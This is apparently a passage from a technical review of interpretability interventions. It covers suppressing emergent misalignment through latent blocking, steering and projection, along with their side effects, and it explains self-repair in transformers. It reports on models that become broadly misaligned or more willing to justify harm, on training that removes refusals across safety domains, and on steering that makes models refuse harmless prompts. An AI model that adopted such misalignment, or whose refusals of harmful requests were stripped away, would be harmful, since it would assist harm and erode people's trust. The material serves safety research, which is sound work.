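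Ustaomeroglu and Qu built 15 further sets of between 20 and 100 latents, drawing on models trained on financial or health advice, among other sources. Larger sets generally reduced misalignment more but tended to make the model worse at the narrow task, and combining a large set with a strong penalty could destabilise training. A set of 42 gave the best balance, cutting misalignment by about 95% across six other kinds of bad data with no loss on the narrow task. Among sets of the same size, the choice of bad dataset used to find the latents made little difference. Latents found using bad health advice also suppressed misalignment during financial training.

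When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure at layer 32, the model's last, it suppressed misalignment much less than at layer 20. They suggest that middle layers offer better control over the behaviour than layers next to the output. However, the SAE they used for layer 32 was trained on the base version of Llama, before its instruction training, so a poorer match between the SAE and the model may explain some of the difference.

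Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer had a large effect, but tracing did not help them choose it. BLOCK-EM's steering tests help with choosing latents within a layer, but they have not been shown to identify the best layer. Showing that would require running the procedure at many more than two layers.

### A direction for reading and a direction for changing

Someone who already has a concept in mind can compute its direction from labelled examples without a search. An accurate probe trained on these examples gives a direction that detects the concept well, but this can differ from the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes.

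Suppose a watery background adds (2, 0) to an image model's activation, and the lighting adds n × (1, 1), where n varies between photographs. If the lighting is similar on average with and without water, it cancels out in the difference of means, which is (2, 0). A probe that used only the first number would make mistakes when the lighting varied a lot. A better probe subtracts the second number from the first, which removes the effect of lighting and gives exactly 2 with water and 0 without. But this probe's direction is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the direction in which water moves the activation.

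A classifier that adds the two numbers has gradient (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the probe's direction, so a reliance penalty along that direction is zero. But the classifier's output rises by 2 whenever the background is water. A penalty along (1, 0), the difference of means after scaling, would detect this dependence.

In Fel and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, the classifier should judge the bird and ignore the background. They found that penalising reliance along the difference of means worked better than penalising it along the directions of the probes they tested.

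The difference of means also includes anything else that differs between the two groups. If every photograph with water also shows a waterbird, subtracting the averages mixes the bird with its background. Fel and colleagues avoided this by placing each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background, so that only the background changed within each pair. Such pairs are rare in language. A harmful answer and a harmless one usually also differ in topic, length and tone, so a direction computed from them may include some of those differences.

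### Several routes to the same behaviour

Even a well-chosen direction may be only one of several that produce the behaviour. Emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, for example, at first seemed to be controlled by a single direction. Researchers fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice and took the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original chat model at a middle layer made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. Projecting one such direction out of a fine-tuned model reduced its misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%, and projecting the same direction out of a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports reduced them from 20.2% to 4.5%.

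The same researchers then induced misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which can only add one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled differently for each token. That vector had a cosine similarity of just 0.04 to the main misalignment direction at the same layer. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.014. The adapter's vector was therefore almost perpendicular to the main direction, though somewhat closer to it than chance would predict.

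There are two likely reasons. First, the adapter's vector may contain some of the main direction mixed with a lot of noise. Projecting the main direction out of that vector alone reduced misalignment by 30%. Projecting it out of the whole activation at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%, and doing so at every layer reduced it by 98%. Second, later layers may turn the two different vectors into similar signals. When the researchers steered the original model with each vector separately, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, far higher than for random vectors.

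This is a problem for a developer who silences one direction at one layer. A second vector can pass through that layer almost unchanged and still have much the same effect in later layers. Silencing at a later layer, after the routes have converged, might block more of them, but BLOCK-EM's weak result at layer 32 suggests that intervening too late also fails.

Some evidence suggests that the narrow behaviour can be separated from the broad one. In a version of the medical model with nine rank-1 adapters, two were associated mainly with bad medical advice and six with general misalignment. Steering with different subsets of the adapters supported this division. If the division holds more widely, a developer could suppress the general components and leave the narrow ones alone, as latent blocking tries to do.

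### Are neurons good targets?

There was good evidence for the common view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In 2023, an OpenAI project rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. If the view is right, pruning a neuron that contributes to harmful advice might also damage an unrelated ability, such as using French grammar or naming chemical elements, with no way to predict which.

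Cammarata, who started that project, now argues that most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons picking up related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. In Qwen3-32B, besides the roughly 90% of neurons with one main function, Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related functions and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

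If this is right, pruning a neuron should mostly damage things related to its main function, and a developer could predict much of the damage from a good description of the neuron. But the estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, whereas pruning removes both. The estimate also depends on how many of the neuron's weak activations it includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and pruning would remove those weak responses too.

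Shone and Dunlap's evidence supports reading neurons more than pruning them. Their figure of about 1% or fewer counts cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. Pruning silences a neuron at all times, so it also removes unrelated functions the neuron performs at other times, as with the "John" neuron described earlier. Blocking only one sign of that neuron's activation would not help, because it adds "John" through negative activations for both the password cracker and the Gospel. A penalty on changes from the original model, like the one in latent blocking, would spare the neuron's existing contribution.

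Neurons have the practical advantage of already being part of the model, so nobody has to train an SAE to find them. Arora and colleagues use gradients to trace a model's computations through its MLP neurons. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find the ones behind trained behaviours, including emergent misalignment. They found that steering models with neurons selected by what activates them and what those neurons add to the output worked about as well as trained methods.

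However clean each neuron is, a developer may need to prune many of them. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests that the number is often large, because changing a few neurons usually leaves the answer intact. Work on sparsity gives a rough idea of how many neurons take part in an ordinary prediction. Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks (about 7.8%), the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

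inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Yet the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, because the larger model has so many more. These counts cover everything a model does to predict a token, so they do not reveal how many neurons carry one unwanted behaviour. But if that number grows in a similar way, a developer pruning a larger model would have a much longer list of neurons to find, and more of their other functions to check.

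## What else is damaged when a component is silenced

Silencing a component removes whatever else the model was using it for. When the component is a direction, a developer can use geometry to calculate part of the damage in advance.

### When two directions overlap

Let u be the direction of concept A, which the developer wants to keep, and v the direction of concept B, which the developer wants to remove. Both have length one, so their dot product is their cosine similarity, ρ. Projecting out B turns u into u − ρv, which has squared length

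1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ².

If v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then ρ = 0.6. Projection sets u's first coordinate to zero, leaving (0, 0.8), which has length 0.8, so A keeps 80% of its strength. At ρ = 0.95, A keeps only about 31%.

Most concepts lose almost nothing. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a ρ of about 0.014, so projecting out one removes about 0.02% of the other's squared length. Projecting out 20 directions removes about 0.4%. Concepts are seriously damaged when their directions lie close to the one removed. Those concepts may well be related to it in meaning, as a question about treating a poisoning is related to a request to poison someone.

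A different linear map can remove B and leave A unchanged, as long as the two directions don't lie on the same line. In the example, the map has to send (1, 0) to (0, 0) and leave (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. Since (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), and the map removes the first part, it has to turn 0.8 × (0, 1) into (0.6, 0.8). It therefore turns (0, 1) into (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25. Anything else in the activation that lies along (0, 1), including noise and unrelated concepts, also becomes 1.25 times as large.

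Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that no linear map can avoid this. Any map that removes B and preserves A must amplify some input by at least

1/√(1 − ρ²).

This amplification factor is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and about 3.2 at ρ = 0.95. A developer who cannot tolerate amplification has to accept damage to A instead. If the map removes B completely and amplifies nothing, it must move A's direction by a distance of at least 1 − √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.2 at ρ = 0.6 and 0.69 at ρ = 0.95. Allowing inputs to double in size lowers the minimum at ρ = 0.95 to 0.38.

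If A and B point in opposite directions (ρ = −1), then u = −v, so any linear map that sends v to zero also sends u to zero.

A network might use such an arrangement to save space. A later layer can read positive values along the shared line as B and negative values as A, which works well if the two concepts rarely occur together. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 small networks and checked how often two chosen features ended up almost opposite (cosine below −0.9). This happened in 13 of 240 networks when the features occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Preventing the features from occurring together also made each one slightly rarer, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of co-occurrence.

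A nonlinear operation can do better. For instance, setting only the positive values along v to zero would remove B and keep A whenever just one is present. But when both are present, they partly cancel. A at strength 0.6 with B at 0.3 produces the same activation as A alone at 0.3, so no later operation on that activation can distinguish the two cases.

### The damage in a toy network

Samanta and colleagues measured the effect in an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The input had 16 features, each present 10% of the time, which the network compressed into four numbers. In 30 of these models, they fixed A and B in opposite directions, so the test shows the worst case.

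Projecting out B's direction raised the mean squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. A network that always output zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, so the projection left the model with nothing useful about A. Samanta and colleagues also tried LEACE, which is designed to remove everything a linear probe could read about a concept while distorting the activations as little as possible, and got an error of 0.044 on A.

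A accounted for only about a third of the total error that projection added, and the other 14 features accounted for the rest. Many of the features overlapped with the removed line because there were 16 of them in four dimensions.

Silencing B at the output avoided this damage. The error on A stayed at 0.020 when Samanta and colleagues divided the weights and the constant that produce B's output by 17, and also when they trained the output layer to suppress B while keeping the encoder fixed. But in this network, both methods removed less of B than the intervention that damaged A, since the four hidden numbers still contained B. A later section covers how much of it can be recovered.

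These calculations apply most directly to projection. Latent blocking should spare concepts that the original model already had, although at its strongest setting the model gave more incoherent answers, as described earlier.

### What preventative steering costs

Preventative steering has had more testing for side effects than the other training-time methods. Some of its developers later used it while teaching a model new facts. Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model hallucinate more, possibly because new facts resemble invented ones in that the model previously had no basis for stating either.

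The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Before this training, the model answered about 6% of questions about the facts correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 93% but also increased hallucination. The researchers then looked for the strength of preventative or inference-time steering that brought hallucination back to its original level.

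| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |
| Inference-time steering | 37% |

The two steered models hallucinated about equally, so the comparison is fair. Preventative steering kept 73 of the 87 points the model had gained, while inference-time steering kept 31. The 14 points lost with preventative steering make sense if learning the facts partly depends on a general tendency to state uncertain things. The added hallucination direction would supply some of that tendency during training, but it is removed afterwards. This result comes from only one model and one set of facts, and the researchers did not test the explanation.

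Despite the loss, the preventatively steered model's score stayed steady on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The test predates the new facts, so none of its questions could depend on them.

### The dispute over MMLU

Anthropic had relied on MMLU for its finding that preventative steering costs little general ability. Two readers questioned that finding.

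One reader said that in the results for the "evil" trait, a steering strength of 1.0 cut the evil score from about 90% to about 50%, but also cut MMLU accuracy from about 58% to about 50%. The other asked whether Anthropic had tried the method on ordinary training data, and suspected that the damage would be greater there.

Anthropic answered the second reader with a preliminary experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a model on correct medical advice while adding the evil direction at a strength of 3.0, which was enough to eliminate the trait when they trained on wrong advice. The original model scored 72.4 on MMLU. After fine-tuning, it scored 68.8 without steering and 72.3 with it. Fine-tuning seems to have lowered the score by 3.6 points, and steering prevented nearly all of that loss. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without steering.

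This answers the second reader well, but it doesn't settle the first objection, which concerns data that make a model evil. The first reader didn't name the model or the dataset. A starting score of 58% is far below 72.4%, so the figures probably come from a different model or a more damaging dataset. Anthropic's charts also plot preventative steering beside inference-time steering, which does reduce MMLU scores, so the reader's numbers may not describe preventative steering.

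Later experiments mostly support Anthropic. When the developers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during training on harmless medical data, MMLU hardly changed. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, the independent audit, covered two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs as the steering strength rose from 0 to 3. But the audit tested only sycophancy and hallucination, so the first reader's point about evil still has no direct answer.

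On harmless data, steering also reduced sycophancy and hallucination to about zero, below the original model's levels. The arithmetic given earlier predicts this kind of overshoot. A developer who wanted to preserve the original personality would have changed it, even though less sycophancy sounds like a benefit.

### Changes in refusal

The audit also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, which Anthropic had not done. The next table gives the results for hallucination steering. All the models were trained on the same kind of data, full of invented facts, and the second column shows the effect of that training without steering. Compliance is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, that the model carried out.

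| Model | Compliance, no steering | Compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering against hallucination changed the models' responses to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in those responses had already happened at a steering strength of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96% in every model.

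There are two reasons to be cautious about this apparent benefit. First, training on the hallucination data had itself damaged refusal. Without steering, Llama carried out 61% of the harmful requests after training on that data and only 8% after training on sycophantic data, so steering may mainly have undone some of the harm. Second, the audit scored only the unsafe prompts in XSTest and left out the safe prompts that look dangerous, so a model that had become quicker to refuse everything would also have looked safer.

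Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and their direction varied by test. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%, while the score on another test of harmful requests, StrongREJECT, fell from 67% to 61%. In Llama, HarmBench compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% and XSTest compliance fell by about two points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so changes of a few points may be noise. The large drops under hallucination steering are less likely to be noise, since they appeared in all three models.

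### Removing refusals in one domain

Training can spread damage in the same way without silencing any particular component. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from refusing one kind of request. A developer might want this for a medical chatbot, which has to answer questions that a general model declines.

They first collected a model's own refusals to a set of prompts, then trained the model to make those refusals less likely than in a frozen copy. The pressure to change weakens as a refusal becomes rarer, which helps limit general damage. The training never showed the model a harmful answer.

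One experiment targeted a broad category of harmful requests called "safety". It measured refusal in that category and in six others on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Refusal score (out of 100) | Mistral before | Mistral after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94 | 37 | 98 | 18 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 93 | 13 |
| Bias | 97 | 40 | 100 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 97 | 100 | 71 |
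| Medical and legal | 46 | 17 | 42 | 33 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 17 | 35 | 7 |
| Privacy | 28 | 10 | 32 | 25 |
| *MMLU accuracy (%)* | 59.1 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 |

In Mistral, refusals fell by about 57 points in the target category and by just as much for cybersecurity and bias, so the intervention was not selective among these three. MMLU scores fell by 1.1 points in Mistral and 0.2 in Qwen.

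The MMLU scores stayed steady partly because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only versions of each model whose accuracy on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. This filter would have excluded a model with obvious general damage, but it did not screen for damage to the other safety domains.

Targeting cybersecurity caused much less spillover. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals fell from 67 to 6 and safety refusals from 94 to 64, while scores in the other domains changed by only a few points. In Qwen, safety refusals fell only from 98 to 91, and the largest drop outside cybersecurity was about ten points, in sensitive content.

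Mushtaq and colleagues compared this pattern with the geometry of the original Mistral model's fifth layer. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to activations on safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with all the other categories. These overlaps match where the damage occurred, as the calculations above would suggest. But the comparison covers only two target categories, so it is weak evidence that overlap causes spillover or could predict it reliably.

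### Subtracting a skill from a robot

Robot control is a stricter test of collateral damage, because a small error early in a movement can ruin the rest of it. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a model of about 1.4 billion parameters that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The model had learned ten tasks, such as opening a drawer.

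They removed a skill by subtracting weights from the finished model. For each task they had a separate expert model, fine-tuned on that task alone. The difference between the expert's weights and the weights it started from is the skill's task vector, τ. The edit is

θ_edited = θ − ατ,

where θ stands for the weights of the ten-task model and α sets the strength. Unlike the earlier methods, this changes weights throughout the network and involves no further training, so the model has no chance to adapt.

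At α = 1, the outcome depended heavily on the skill. For five of the ten skills, success on the target task fell to 15% or less, while the other tasks kept about 58% of their original success rate on average. The edit failed to remove three skills, two of which still succeeded every time. For the remaining two, it removed the target skill but also ruined performance on every other task.

Wang, Guo and colleagues took the five skills they could remove, chose the best edit strength for each and tested the edited models from new starting positions. Each target task failed in all 20 attempts. Success on the other tasks averaged 52% of its original level, ranging from 78% after one edit to 4% after another. Four of the five edits reduced success on at least one unrelated task to zero. The edited robots had often lost some skills altogether and kept others, so the 52% average does not mean they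 did every task about half as well.

Removing several skills at once was worse. Subtracting two task vectors, even at reduced strength, cut success on the remaining tasks to 10%. Subtracting three or more left the robot unable to do anything. If the same is true of language models, a developer cannot test each edit separately and assume that the combination is safe.

The direction of the subtracted vector clearly matters, because subtracting a random vector of the same size reduced success on the target by only 25%. But the average cosine similarity between task vectors, which compares their directions in the weights, did not explain which edits did the most harm.

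### A survey of 67 behaviours

Evidence from inference-time steering is less direct, but there is more of it because steering requires no training. It can show which behaviours share internal components.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, examined 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness, taking initiative and detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means direction and checked whether steering along it changed the behaviour as intended. It did for 47 to 52 behaviours, depending on the model. They then steered along each working direction at five strengths, on 96 prompts, and had another model score every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

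Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours were coupled, meaning that steering one reliably changed the other. Steering a single behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. Coupled behaviours typically moved by a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points, though some moved by more than a full point. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing a model's activations does not by itself explain these changes.

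About 64% of the variation in the side effects lay along a single axis, from longer, more elaborate answers to shorter ones. For example, a developer who steers a model toward taking initiative is also likely to get more explanation. But about half of the couplings between behaviours remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed this axis, so length and detail account for only part of the coupling.

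The couplings were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model more open about its uncertainty, but steering toward that openness made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour affected the other, the two effects went in opposite directions.

This limits what a developer can learn from ρ. The cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A, so it cannot explain an effect that changes sign when A and B are swapped. Across the three models, the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction also did not indicate that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

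Projection removes ρ² of an overlapping direction's squared length at the layer where the developer intervenes, but the final change in behaviour depends on how later layers use what remains. Ong and colleagues got better predictions by estimating how a change at one layer spreads to later ones, using only text from the unsteered model. They correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. A similar forecast for silencing during training would be harder, because it would also have to predict how the weights change.

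### Why MMLU can miss the damage

A large fall in MMLU is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a steady score is much weaker evidence that nothing has, partly because the score is an average over many subjects. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly in every subject, and silencing a component destroys its knowledge of one subject that makes up 1% of the exam. If it now guesses among the four options on those questions, it gets about 25% of them right. Its overall score falls by only about 0.45 points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

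The format of the exam matters too, because an MMLU question asks for one letter and so does not test whether the model can still write a sensible paragraph. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward six personas at inference. For all but the hallucination persona, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of their original values, even at strengths where the models' writing had become incoherent. One likely reason is that they steered only the response tokens, and a one-letter answer has hardly any. Scores on an instruction-following test fell a little, but only after the writing had broken down. Perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, did not reliably track the collapse either.

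The exam also contains few of the situations in which a safety intervention is likely to go wrong. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied methods that steer a model at inference to make it refuse harmful requests. They took harmful requests that a model had answered and wrote ten similar but harmless requests for each. Five copied the structure of the original, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent context.

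One of the methods, conditional activation steering, is meant to be selective, because it adds a refusal direction only when the prompt's activations match a chosen pattern. It had these effects:

| Model | Change in MMLU | Harmless neighbours answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.07 points | 97.1% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.52 points | 98.8% | 76.8% |

The models began refusing roughly a quarter of the harmless prompts near the target, though their MMLU scores barely changed. The prompts Llama refused mostly shared the harmful request's structure, while those Gemma refused mostly shared its vocabulary. By contrast, a method that steers on every prompt cut the MMLU score of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model by 20.8 points.

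Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, also found that reasoning changed less than other behaviour. They steered three models at inference to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, then used 17 datasets to measure what else changed. Reasoning scores typically changed by less than 2%. The largest shifts were in moral and political judgements and in social behaviour such as sycophancy.

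### Measurements that would catch it

The most useful comparison is with a model that went through the same fine-tuning without silencing, because comparing only with the original model mixes the effects of silencing with those of fine-tuning. In Anthropic's medical experiment, the steered model showed no apparent change from the original but was 3.5 points better than the model fine-tuned without steering. The audit's models had lost much of their tendency to refuse before steering began.

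Developers should choose tests based on the behaviour they are removing. A developer who silences a feature linked to dangerous chemistry should test the model on ordinary chemistry questions, including ones that share words or form with the dangerous ones. The developer should also score harmful requests in other domains separately, because Mushtaq and colleagues found most of the damage there. Safe prompts that merely look harmful need a separate score too, and a later section discusses models that refuse them. If the fine-tuning was supposed to teach something, the developer also has to test directly whether the model learned it, as the experiment with 1,000 new facts did.

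Scores should stay separate where possible, because the average of the robot's nine other tasks hid complete failures in some of them. But a method can look better on a single measure than it does overall. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects in two Gemma models. Some steering methods did better than prompting on a particular measure, but across all eleven, none offered a better trade-off than prompting between achieving the intended change and avoiding damage.

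All these tests require someone to guess where the damage might be. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. The procedure gives the original and modified models the same prompts and collects their full written answers. One language model reads some of the pairs and proposes a difference between the two models' answers. A second language model then uses that description to try to tell which model wrote answers it has not seen before. The procedure reports the difference if the second model does this reliably, after a correction for the number of descriptions tried.

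Pope and colleagues applied this to a Llama model with eight billion parameters after changing ten facts in it with ROME, the editing method described earlier. The model's answers to a standard set of yes-or-no questions about personality and values barely changed, but its written answers changed a lot. They strayed into discussing Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and one of the edits had involved Albania's capital, Tirana. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

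They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 135 sets of prompts about personality and values, the procedure found no differences. On 50 sets of prompts to complete factual passages, many of them about people, it found about ten. The differences were mild: the modified model more often left blanks or assigned people the wrong roles. Even an automated search can only find damage that its prompts bring out, so it will tend to miss failures that are rare or that appear only when someone is trying to cause them.

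## Redundancy: how other components compensate at once

Silencing a component often changes a model's output less than the component's own contribution would suggest, because other components partly compensate. This effect, called self-repair, happens within a single forward pass, before any weights change. Removing the component alters the residual stream that later layers receive, so their outputs change too.

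Researchers usually measure self-repair in logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. A component adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector raises or lowers the correct token's logit by an amount called the component's direct effect. Suppose an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later computation has made up the other 0.3, which is the self-repair.

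### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The first known case came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model prefers the correct name to the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. The paper traced most of this ability to 26 heads. In the last step, three "name mover" heads attend to the unrepeated name and copy it to the output.

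To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is correct. Several later heads that normally do little to copy the correct name then began copying it. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

Two other heads in the circuit, the negative name movers, also attend to the correct name but lower its logit, perhaps because hedging reduces the loss when the model is wrong. They suppress a name that earlier layers already favour, so when the name movers are removed, there is less for them to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads. The backup heads contribute through a different mechanism.

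### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so a model would do better in training if it had backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a language model trained without dropout, a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

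"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" tested how a model compensates for a disabled layer, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, the experiment disabled one whole attention layer by replacing its output with the one it had produced on a different prompt. In the paper's examples, a single later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

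Some late MLP layers also compensated. In the intact model, these layers lower the logit of the most likely token, but they lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that token was removed. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

Compensation varied by layer. Early layers have almost no direct effect on the answer, but disabling them did a lot of damage because so much later computation depends on them. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

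### A noisy process with several causes

Disabling a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads instead and used ordinary text from models' training data rather than one narrow task. Many heads in later layers still showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes.

The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism, and they described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

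Some of the compensation comes from normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. If an attention head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, removing the head makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining contributions to the logits end up larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If normalisation then scales the rest up by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

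The other mechanism, anti-erasure, resembles the response of the late MLP layers. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head's output, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.7, even though no component has taken over the head's function.

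A few neurons often provide much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one silenced head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the responsive neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

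Rushing and Nanda also tentatively suggest why models might have backup heads. Each layer may refine a draft answer held in the residual stream. Several heads could then do the same job, and the earliest would usually do it first. In GPT-2 Small, the backup heads copy names in some ordinary text. They also start copying in the name-completion task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, backup heads do not exist just to compensate for ablations, which the model never encounters in normal use.

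### Ablation as a dose

All these studies compare an intact model with one that has had a component removed. From these two conditions alone, a researcher cannot tell whether another component switches on when the first is removed or was already responding in proportion to the first component's signal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the signal gradually. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked the models to answer "True" or "False". In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry much of the verdict. They then set the core's activation to chosen values and measured how later components responded.

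The dose, λ, expresses how much of the original signal the core still carries:

- At λ = 1, the core has its normal activation for the statement.
- At λ = 0, its activation is halfway between its values for the true and false statements, so it carries no information about which is which.
- At λ = −1, it has the activation belonging to the opposite statement.

For a statement x and its partner x′, let a(x) and a(x′) be the core's normal activations, m their midpoint, and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the core's activation to a value v then gives a dose of

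λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

If a core neuron has an activation of 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes the signal. Neurons are usually silenced by setting them to zero, which here changes the signal instead of removing it. For the true statement, m = 3 and Δ = −2, so the dose is 2 × 3/(−2) = −3, which gives the later layers strong evidence for "False". For the false statement, the dose is +3, which strengthens the original signal.

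Replacing an activation with its average gives a dose near zero over a balanced set of statements, but not for every pair. When a neuron's two activations are close together, Δ is small and even a slightly misplaced average gives a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. Borrowing an activation from another prompt, as McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda did, also gives an unpredictable dose. In the true/false task, the borrowed value might come from a statement with the same verdict, which gives a dose near 1, or the opposite verdict, which gives a dose near −1. Some of the noise in earlier measurements may therefore come from uncontrolled doses.

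### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later component's contribution to the correct verdict follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ.

E at a given dose is how far the margin between the correct and incorrect answers falls when the component's activation is replaced with the one it would have on the partner statement. E is positive when the component supports the correct verdict and negative when the component opposes it. The term "own" is the contribution that remains when the core carries no signal. The slope, γ, measures how strongly the component responds to the core.

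A component with a negative γ is a counterweight: as the core's signal grows, it supports the verdict less or opposes it more. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. The table below gives an invented worked example of each.

| Dose λ | Counterweight: own = 0.5, γ = −1.5 | Relay: own = 0.5, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full signal) | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 (no signal) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
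| −1 (opposite signal) | 2.0 | −1.0 |

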